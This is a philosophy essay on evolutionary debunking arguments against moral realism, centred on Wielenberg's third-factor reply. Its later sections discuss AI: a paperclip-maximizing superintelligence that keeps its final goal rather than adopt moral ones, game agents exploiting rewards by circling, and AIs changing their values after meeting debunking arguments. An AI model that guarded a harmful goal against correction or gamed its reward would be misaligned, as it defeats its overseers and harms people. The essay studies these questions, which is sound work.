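Korman and Locke think that the real problem for third-factor realists is something they have already conceded, which the debate about circularity misses. Moral beliefs have an *explanatory connection* to moral facts if either explains the other. A shared third factor doesn't count. Wielenberg admits that there is no such connection. Korman and Locke argue that this admission immediately removes the justification for his moral beliefs, so he can't use them to show that moral beliefs are reliable.

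Suppose you ask a magic 8-ball, a toy that gives random answers, who has a crush on you, and you believe its answers. Once you realize that other people's feelings have no influence on the answers, you should give up those beliefs. One explanation is that the missing connection shows that you could easily have been wrong, or that you would have believed the same thing whatever the truth was. If so, a person who can show that her beliefs don't have these faults may keep them. Korman and Locke think instead that learning of the missing connection is enough by itself to require giving up the beliefs.

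Philosophers call a belief *safe* if the believer could not easily have been wrong about the matter, and *sensitive* if she would not have held it had it been false. If Wielenberg's premises are true in every possible world, the belief "I have rights" is both. It is safe because nobody could hold it and be wrong, and it is sensitive because a being without rights would lack the faculties needed to form it.

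Korman and Locke argue that this doesn't help, because a belief can seem safe to the person who holds it and still be one she ought to give up. In their example, Jack sees a streak in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and believes that a proton caused it. He believes this because some Martians, who had persuaded him of their superior intellect, told him that protons cause such streaks. Jack later learns that the Martians had done no physics and merely liked the sound of the word "proton". A deep law of Martian psychology makes them like it, so they could not easily have told him anything else.

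Jack tries to defend his belief by arguing that protons do cause these streaks, and that this could not easily have been otherwise because it is a matter of natural law. He adds that he could not easily have believed otherwise, given what Martians are like, and concludes that his belief is safe. But it clearly isn't rational for him to keep it. Korman and Locke think this is because he knows his belief has nothing to do with what causes the streaks.

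A realist may object that Wielenberg has a third factor and Jack does not, so Korman and Locke change the case. Jack now learns in some ordinary way that a proton has just been fired through the chamber. Without looking, he relies on what the Martians told him and concludes that there is a streak. There is one, and the firing of the proton explains both the streak and his belief in it. Jack therefore has a third-factor explanation, but he still shouldn't believe that there is a streak, because he isn't entitled to the assumption that protons leave streaks.

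### Jack and the rights-holder

Korman and Locke's main example of a moral belief is that it is good to feed one's children, but their objection can be applied to rights as follows:

1. Wielenberg concedes that a woman's rights don't explain her belief that she has them, and her belief doesn't explain her rights.
2. He makes the same concession about moral beliefs in general, including the belief that certain faculties are enough for rights.
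3. If the concession alone defeats a belief, both of these beliefs are defeated.
4. He needs the belief about faculties to show that the woman's belief is safe and sensitive, and he is no longer entitled to it.

The faculties correspond to the proton, and the woman's rights correspond to the streak. The principle that anyone with such faculties has rights corresponds to what the Martians said. The comparison seems fair in one important respect. A third factor reassures a person only if she is entitled to believe that it is a third factor, and in Wielenberg's reply that requires a moral belief.

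The cases differ in other respects. Jack relied on testimony and could ask a physicist, while people who believe in rights usually find the belief compelling in itself and have nobody to ask. Korman and Locke answer the point about testimony by letting us suppose that Jack was brainwashed into finding the claim about protons intuitive, in which case he still ought to give it up.

A more serious difference is that Jack learns not only that an explanatory connection is missing but also that his informants knew no physics, which is good evidence that they are unreliable about it. Koon's independence requirement would therefore also explain why Jack may not use their claim to defend itself, so the example doesn't prove that a missing connection defeats a belief directly. But Koon's explanation would rule out Wielenberg's premise too, so the difference helps him only if Vavova is right that evolution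 gives us no comparable evidence of error about morality.

### Modal security

The strongest realist answer is probably Justin Clarke-Doane's. His principle of *modal security* states that information can undermine our beliefs of some kind only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both safe and sensitive. He first defended it in articles from 2015 and 2016 and returned to it with Dan Baras in "Modal Security" (2021). If the principle is true, a realist can admit that there is no explanatory connection and keep her moral beliefs, as long as the admission gives her no reason to think they are unsafe or insensitive.

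Clarke-Doane supports the principle by asking how information could oblige us to give up our beliefs if it did nothing to threaten our judgment that they were almost bound to be true. Korman and Locke reply that information can threaten a judgment in two ways. It can *rebut* the judgment, by giving us reason to think that it is false, or *undercut* it, by showing that our reasons don't support it. They claim that the missing connection undercuts the moral beliefs from which realists infer that their beliefs are safe. Realists then have no way to tell whether their beliefs are bound to be true.

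This shows that direct defeat is a coherent idea, but not that it happens, since Clarke-Doane would deny that the missing connection undercuts anything. The dispute therefore depends on examples, and Korman and Locke have one that bears closely on Wielenberg's premise. Lois finds it intuitively obvious that Goldbach's conjecture (every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes) is true. She then discovers that a hypnotist gave her this intuition after flipping a coin to choose between it and its opposite. If the conjecture is true, it is necessarily true, and on a view once popular among philosophers it follows trivially that she would not have believed it if it were false. Lois can therefore call her belief sensitive, but she should still give it up.

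Wielenberg's premise about faculties and rights is also true in every possible world if it is true at all, so belief in it could be sensitive for that reason alone. The reply therefore has to rely on safety, which Lois's belief lacks because the coin could easily have landed the other way. Whether people could easily have had different beliefs about what gives a being rights is part of the question of luck.

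A defender of modal security might say that Jack's belief isn't safe either. Lutz counts a belief as safe only if the same method would produce true beliefs in all similar situations, and Jack's method of trusting Martians who choose words for their sound could easily have given him false beliefs about something else. But Lutz has another case that avoids this answer. A stage hypnotist who knows no chemistry makes Connie believe, whenever she hears a bell, that methane is a compound of carbon and hydrogen. This method can produce only that one belief, which couldn't be false, yet Connie is still right only by accident.

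Lutz takes the case to show that knowledge requires both safety and a link to the facts. Wielenberg can fairly reply that his own case is different, because the bell has nothing to do with the composition of methane, whereas on his view the faculties that make the belief in rights possible also make the rights exist. But this reply again assumes step 1.

### The premise that no third factor covers

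Korman and Locke still need to say which explanatory connections a belief must have to be justified. A justified belief need not explain, or be explained by, the fact it is about. If I see a fire in the fireplace and conclude that smoke is coming out of the chimney, my belief is justified even though the smoke doesn't explain it. Korman and Locke suggest that a belief about a subject must have an explanatory connection with *some* facts about that subject. My belief about the smoke meets this condition because I have seen smoke come from chimneys before. They admit that it is hard to say which subjects count, since a belief about tomorrow's sunset also seems to be about the future, and no future fact explains it.

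A more generous debunker could let a belief pass if the believer can reasonably think either that the fact explains the belief or that some third factor explains both. The belief "I have rights" would then seem to pass, with the faculties as the third factor. But the principle that those faculties are enough for rights has to pass the same test. Wielenberg concedes that moral facts don't explain moral beliefs, so the principle doesn't explain why people accept it. He also holds that nothing explains why the principle is true, so no third factor can explain both its truth and our belief in it. The realist must therefore give up the principle. Without it, she has no reason to think that the faculties explain her rights, so she must also give up the belief that she has rights.

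This argument is probably the hardest for Wielenberg to answer, because it relies on his own claim that explanation stops at the making relation. He could reply that it proves too much, since perhaps nothing explains why contradictions can't be true either, and nobody should stop believing that they can't. Korman and Locke accept that their objection extends to similar defenses of mathematical knowledge, which many philosophers will count as a reason to doubt the objection. Wielenberg could also say that basic principles are exempt, since there is nothing more basic to explain them. But then the aliens could claim the same exemption for their principle about radioactivity.

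Korman and Locke think a realist can still answer their argument by finding an explanatory connection between moral facts and our moral beliefs, and they mention three possibilities. Moral facts might be natural facts that helped to shape our beliefs, God might have arranged for evolution to produce reliable moral faculties, or we might apprehend moral facts through something like perception. Wielenberg rejects all three, since he holds that moral facts are non-natural and that morality doesn't depend on God, and he posits no special moral faculty. He therefore has to deny that moral knowledge requires an explanatory connection.

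## Is the match still luck, and would a capable AI reach the same moral truths?

In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin wrote that if people were reared under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Secular Frontier's *Do the Bee Police Enforce God’s Law?* takes the passage to express a worry that a morality based on human biology would hold only for humans. In the next lines, quoted by Moral Apologetics, Darwin adds that mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters and nobody would think of interfering.

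If the bee people are as clever as we are, Wielenberg would have to say that they have rights, and that any of them who believes "I have rights" is correct. But their brothers would have rights too, and the sisters feel obliged to kill them. The sisters would probably also reject the principle that having certain faculties is enough to have rights, because it would protect the brothers. Wielenberg needs his own belief in that principle to be safe, but if people could easily have turned out like the bees, they could easily have been wrong about what gives a being rights.

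### Johnson's objection

Adam Johnson argues in Moral Apologetics' *Sweeping Contingency Under the Rug (Part 3)* that Wielenberg has only moved the luck elsewhere. On Wielenberg's view, the faculties give a being rights in every possible world, but they produce moral beliefs through an ordinary causal link that could have been different. Beings with faculties like ours might therefore have had quite different moral beliefs, or none.

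Johnson borrows an illustration from Greg Welty about Fermat's Last Theorem. Our cognitive faculties make us able to prove the theorem, and they may also lead us to believe that we can, but we can easily imagine beings who have the ability without the belief. Similarly, Johnson says, some people have rights but don't believe they do. This is true, but it shows only that people can have rights without believing it. Plenty of people have wrongly believed that they could prove the theorem, whereas if Wielenberg's argument is sound, no one can wrongly believe that they have rights.

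Johnson also relies on Wielenberg's remark that without contingency there is no luck. He reads it as an admission that contingency implies luck, which doesn't follow. It is contingent that my kettle boils when I switch it on, but I am not lucky when it does. A true belief is lucky in the worrying sense if it could easily have been false, so Johnson needs the bee people to be a close possibility, not just an imaginable one.

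### Could evolution have produced a different morality?

Wielenberg agrees that any luck must lie in our psychology, because the basic moral principles could not have been different. He therefore asks how far the laws of nature allow species to evolve with moral principles radically unlike ours. At one extreme, under a hypothesis he calls Extreme Specificity, the laws guarantee that any being able to form moral beliefs will accept all the true moral principles and no false ones. If that hypothesis were true and the laws could not have been different, our being right would involve no luck.

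Wielenberg thinks the hypothesis, ES, is false, but that we may be "closer to ES than some philosophers have suggested". In a passage that Moral Apologetics quotes, he uses the example of the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits causing harm as a side effect but not as a means. He writes that, for all we know, any evolutionary process that made us capable of moral judgment would also have given us this principle. He ends *Robust Ethics* by recommending some agnosticism about how lucky we are to have moral knowledge.

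Johnson finds it much harder to believe that the laws of nature are necessary than that God, if he exists, exists necessarily. If someone objects that different laws are easy to imagine, Wielenberg answers that it is also easy to imagine that there is no God. Most theists still hold that God exists necessarily, so they can't treat imagination as a guide to what is possible. Johnson accepts this but points out that evolution has in fact branched in many directions and produced radically different organisms.

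The branching is weaker evidence than it looks. Actual bees don't think about duty, so they aren't an example of a species with a different morality, and humans are the only species we know of that clearly forms moral beliefs. But humans disagree a good deal about morality. *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?* (McKay 2023) cites the philosopher Matthew Braddock's point that some moral judgments that seem obvious in Western democracies, such as that women are entitled to education, don't catch on easily in many parts of the world, even among reflective people. This disagreement makes it hard to believe that nature leaves very little room for moral error, though it doesn't make bee morality a close possibility.

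How much Wielenberg gains by saying "for all we know" depends on who has the burden of proof. If Clarke-Doane's principle of modal security is correct, the debunker must give us a reason to doubt that our beliefs are safe, and uncertainty about the bees may be enough to block her argument. But if the realist has to show that his beliefs are safe, uncertainty isn't enough.

### Are we lucky to exist?

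In the Moral Apologetics essay that also questioned the value of reason, Mark Linville finds an earlier coincidence, in the existence of moral agents. He takes the point from George Santayana's criticism of Bertrand Russell, who believed in timeless values and also in a universe without purposes. Linville thinks that if it was true before the Big Bang that conscious moral agents ought to exist, it is astonishing that natural forces with no such aim produced them. Even if evolution tends to give moral agents a morality like ours, he says, someone still has to explain why nature produces moral agents at all.

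Wielenberg had put this question aside in a footnote, where he wrote that a person may be lucky to exist, but that this is a separate issue and belongs with arguments about the fine-tuning of the universe. He seems to be right. A woman who survives a plane crash by chance is lucky to be alive, but she isn't lucky to be correct in believing that she is alive. Linville's coincidence also requires that moral agents *ought* to exist, but Wielenberg's argument needs only the claim that if beings with certain faculties exist, they have rights. *Luck* (2017) argues more generally that debunkers talk about luck without distinguishing the kinds that can lead to a true belief, and that the kind evolution supports may have little bearing on knowledge.

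### Can a common explanation leave a coincidence?

Bhogal raises a harder objection for Wielenberg in *What's the Coincidence in Debunking?*. He lets realists start from their moral beliefs, so he doesn't accuse them of circularity. He argues that robust realism leaves the match between moral beliefs and moral facts a big coincidence even if a third factor explains both, and that we have reason to reject theories that involve big coincidences.

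Suppose you and I each toss a fair coin every day in our own homes, and the coins always land the same way. Both series of tosses go back to the Big Bang, and if the laws of nature are deterministic, the early state of the universe made the match inevitable. Nobody would feel that this explained the match. Cosmologists faced a similar case in reality. The background radiation left from the early universe has almost exactly the same temperature, 2.725 kelvin, in regions so far apart that they could never have interacted on older versions of the Big Bang theory. The early universe was a common cause of all these temperatures, but physicists still thought those versions made the match a coincidence, and they saw this as a powerful reason to reject them.

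Other common causes do remove a coincidence. If my friend tells me that she means to go to a concert, her intention explains both my belief that she is there and the fact that she is. Bhogal proposes a test to separate the two kinds of case. A match between two things is a coincidence if the best explanation of it merely repeats the explanation of each, and not a coincidence if we can explain it in some other way. For example, in the eighteenth century John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of 82 years. One could explain this by tracing the causes of every birth, but there is a better explanation. Selection pushes the numbers of males and females toward equality at maturity, and since more boys die young, more boys have to be born.

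Bhogal thinks that third-factor replies, including Wielenberg's, fail this test. His example is the belief that one should feed one's children. Selection explains why people hold the belief, and the value of survival explains why it is true, but combining these explanations still only explains the belief and its truth separately.

This seems right about Enoch's version, but Bhogal doesn't work through beliefs about rights, and they may pass. If Wielenberg's argument is sound, it explains why all beliefs in one's own rights are true without explaining how anyone came to hold them. That is much more like the explanation of the London births than like the coins. A debunker can still ask why the faculties needed for thinking about rights also confer them. Wielenberg holds that nothing explains why faculties confer rights, so he has replaced many coincidences with one unexplained principle, and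 only for this kind of belief.

### The argument that a superintelligence would be moral

Darwin's bee people could reason as well as we do and still have a different morality. The same problem arises for a machine that reasons better than anyone and didn't evolve at all. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. *The domain of orthogonality* quotes Bostrom, who uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". In his best-known example, a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than any human) wants only to maximize the number of paperclips and turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

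Some realists have a reason to expect better:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Greater intelligence brings more true beliefs.
3. These include beliefs about what one morally ought to do.
4. Beliefs about what one ought to do shape one's goals.
5. So a sufficiently intelligent AI would have morally good goals.

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* discusses a version of this argument by Olle Häggström. Häggström's version assumes that we can know moral truths and bases step 4 on moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of philosophers who specialize in the nature of morality accepted or leaned toward realism, and 41% internalism. But Dung notes that realists are probably less likely than others to be internalists, so fewer philosophers may hold both views than these figures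 suggest.

Wielenberg's account gives no support to step 3, although he accepts step 1 and thinks that people have moral knowledge. A cleverer physicist can build a better proton detector because protons affect detectors, but on Wielenberg's view wrongness affects nothing, so a more intelligent mind has no further traces of it to find. Its moral beliefs will be true only if whatever produced them is connected in the right way with the features that make acts right or wrong, and intelligence does not guarantee that connection. Wielenberg writes about human beings, so extending his view to machines is an inference.

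Intelligence would still help a system learn the facts it needs to apply moral principles. A system that already condemned cruelty would recognize more cases of it if it understood better which animals can suffer. If it knew that some beings have rights because they can reason and plan, it might recognize the rights of other such beings more consistently than slaveholders did. In both cases the system needs a true moral principle to begin with.

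### Can reasoning supply the starting points?

A realist could instead claim that we discover moral truth by reasoning. William FitzPatrick holds that moral reflection can become independent of its evolutionary origins, as mathematical reflection has. We believe that the Taliban's treatment of girls is wrong, he says, because we have grasped why it is wrong. Unlike Wielenberg's, this defense lets moral facts explain moral beliefs. If it worked for humans, it would also give some reason to expect moral knowledge from an AI that reasoned well.

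McKay objects, much as Street did, that moral reflection has to start from intuitions that evolution or culture has already shaped. He compares the moral thinker to a scientist whose incompetent assistants have brought him bad data. If the scientist has no other data, careful thought won't make his conclusions true. FitzPatrick objects that this assumes our moral beliefs are mostly wrong. McKay replies that he assumes only that the intuitions behind them are probably misleading, and argues from that to a conclusion about the beliefs.

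McKay denies that his objection also undermines science and mathematics. Primates who couldn't count or recognize causes died sooner, so selection favored true beliefs about such things, and later reasoning could build on those beliefs. McKay doesn't discuss AI, but this contrast with morality applies to it quite well. An AI can test a prediction about the world and learn from its mistakes, but if moral facts have no effects, it can't learn from an experiment that a moral principle is false.

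Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau offer a way around McKay's objection by arguing that some moral truths, such as that cruelty is wrong, follow from the concepts involved. Anyone who fully understood the concepts could know these truths, so an AI that mastered moral language might know them too. McKay replies that mastering a concept doesn't show that anything falls under it, since we can know that mermaids have tails even though there are no mermaids. He adds that philosophers who deny all moral truths understand the concepts perfectly well. The second reply is more convincing. The mermaid comparison is weak because everyone agrees that people sometimes hurt animals for fun, and we have no similar evidence of mermaids. But if understanding moral words were enough to know moral truths, we wouldn't expect the people who have thought hardest about those words to disagree.

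### Would an AI have the faculties, or only the beliefs?

A capable AI could probably reason and set its own goals, but it might not be able to suffer or feel happiness, which are also on Wielenberg's list of faculties that give a being rights. The faculties on that list differ from those needed to believe that one has rights. This difference hardly matters for human beings, but it could matter a great deal for an AI, because a machine without feelings might falsely believe that it had rights. If Wielenberg avoided this by saying that reasoning and choice are enough, a machine that had them would have rights whether or not it felt anything. He doesn't make either claim about AI, but his premises would require him to choose between them.

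If an AI had all the faculties, its belief that it had rights would be true however it had acquired those faculties, so it wouldn't matter that it had never evolved. But a language model could produce the sentence "I have rights" just because so many people have written it, so the sentence would be poor evidence that the model had the faculties, or even the belief.

Training on human texts might take the place of evolution in linking an AI's beliefs about *human* rights to the facts. If people's faculties both give them rights and lead them to write that they have rights, an AI that learns from their writing will have a true belief about human rights for the same reason they do, with one more step in between. Similarly, in the earlier autumn example, someone who had only a photograph of the turning leaves could still predict colder weather. But the AI would also learn human errors from these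 texts, including centuries of claims that some races are inferior. To tell the errors from the truths, it would need principles, and it would have learned those from the same people. This argument again extends Wielenberg's view beyond what he discusses, and it gives no reason to think that an AI would discover moral truths that people have missed.

### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

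Even an AI with perfect moral knowledge might not act on it. Dung accepts that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world, but he argues that if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it normally has no reason to adopt a different goal, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips. In a shorter summary of the paper, he compares the AI to a football player who wants his team to win. The player has good reason not to start wanting the other team to win, since he might then change sides.

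The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that people can reconsider their goals, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. Dung replies that it may have the ability but no motive to use it. People do sometimes change what they ultimately want, but he suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of. This comparison isn't very persuasive, because people have starved themselves for a cause. His better answer is that developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward they specify, and a very wide range of rewards will work. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because that earned the most points.

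Dung argues that internalism, on which nobody can judge that killing is wrong and be entirely unmoved, doesn't rule out a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism, in Dung's view, is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. Internalists already have to deal with the amoralist, who can discuss ethics expertly but doesn't care about it, and they usually say that such a person isn't making genuine moral judgments. They would have to say the same of the superintelligence. Bostrom likewise allows that an excellent planner might lack whatever it takes to understand moral facts fully.

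Peter Railton, however, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. He points to studies of cognitive deficits in psychopaths, and suspects that moral sensitivity would be hard to remove from a highly intelligent system without damaging the rest of its intelligence. If so, step 4 might usually hold in practice, even though exceptions are possible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2023) quotes his further remark that anyone who accepts the thesis in its practical form can't regard education as a means of moral improvement.

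Aaronson's example offers some support, but those scientists had ordinary human sympathies and upbringings, and many were Jewish or had Jewish colleagues and relatives, so they had reasons to oppose Hitler that were unrelated to their intelligence. A defender of the orthogonality thesis can agree that education often improves people who already care about others. Railton's suggestion is harder to dismiss, and Dung leaves a related question open. Training on a narrow reward can produce a superb game player, but some rewards may be unable to produce a system that handles a wide range of real tasks.

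### Which human values should an AI have?

If a capable AI won't find moral truth by itself, people will have to give it values, and debunking arguments make it harder to say which. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) apply these arguments to the alignment problem, which is how to make sure AI systems act on appropriate values. They argue that if evolution has left human values hopelessly mistaken, engineers can't even make a reasonable guess at the right ones. Engineers might tell the AI to follow whatever moral theory is true, but they would be relying on their own value judgment in choosing that instruction, and the same doubt applies to that judgment.

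Dale and Saad think such sweeping arguments are probably the least plausible. But even if one is unsound, an engineer whose evidence misleadingly supported it should not simply carry on with the values she had. More limited arguments would leave smaller gaps. If one of them undermined our preference for our own species, for example, we might no longer know how to weigh the interests of humans against those of AIs. Wielenberg's reply could let the engineer start from respect for the rights of any being with the relevant faculties, but it wouldn't show her how to weigh those rights against anything else. Dale and Saad mention third-factor explanations only in a footnote, so this use of the reply is also an inference.

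An AI could also encounter debunking arguments and change its values. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by hiding the arguments, because the premises are scattered across huge amounts of text and a capable system might notice that someone had removed them. The AI would also have a debunking story about its own values, because it would know that humans had chosen them and that humans often influence other people's values for reasons unrelated to truth. Wielenberg's reply would help the AI keep its belief in rights only if the AI already accepted that having certain faculties is enough to have rights.

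Training an AI to respond well to debunking arguments isn't easy either. It could imitate people or learn from their feedback, but experts disagree about which of these arguments are good, and there is no large, agreed set of responses to learn from. Dale and Saad think an AI should err toward changing its values too little, since a bad change could make a safe system dangerous. They propose a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, which can act only when most or all members agree.

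For example, Dale and Saad imagine fine-tuning three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 to think like a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would give all three copies made-up evidence that the belief that early death is bad has nothing to do with moral truth. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist. A single vote against would prevent the killing. But three copies of one model learned from the same texts, and an argument that persuades one of them might persuade them all. Dale and Saad also suggest using models with different architectures and training data, which would probably make it more likely that at least one votes no.
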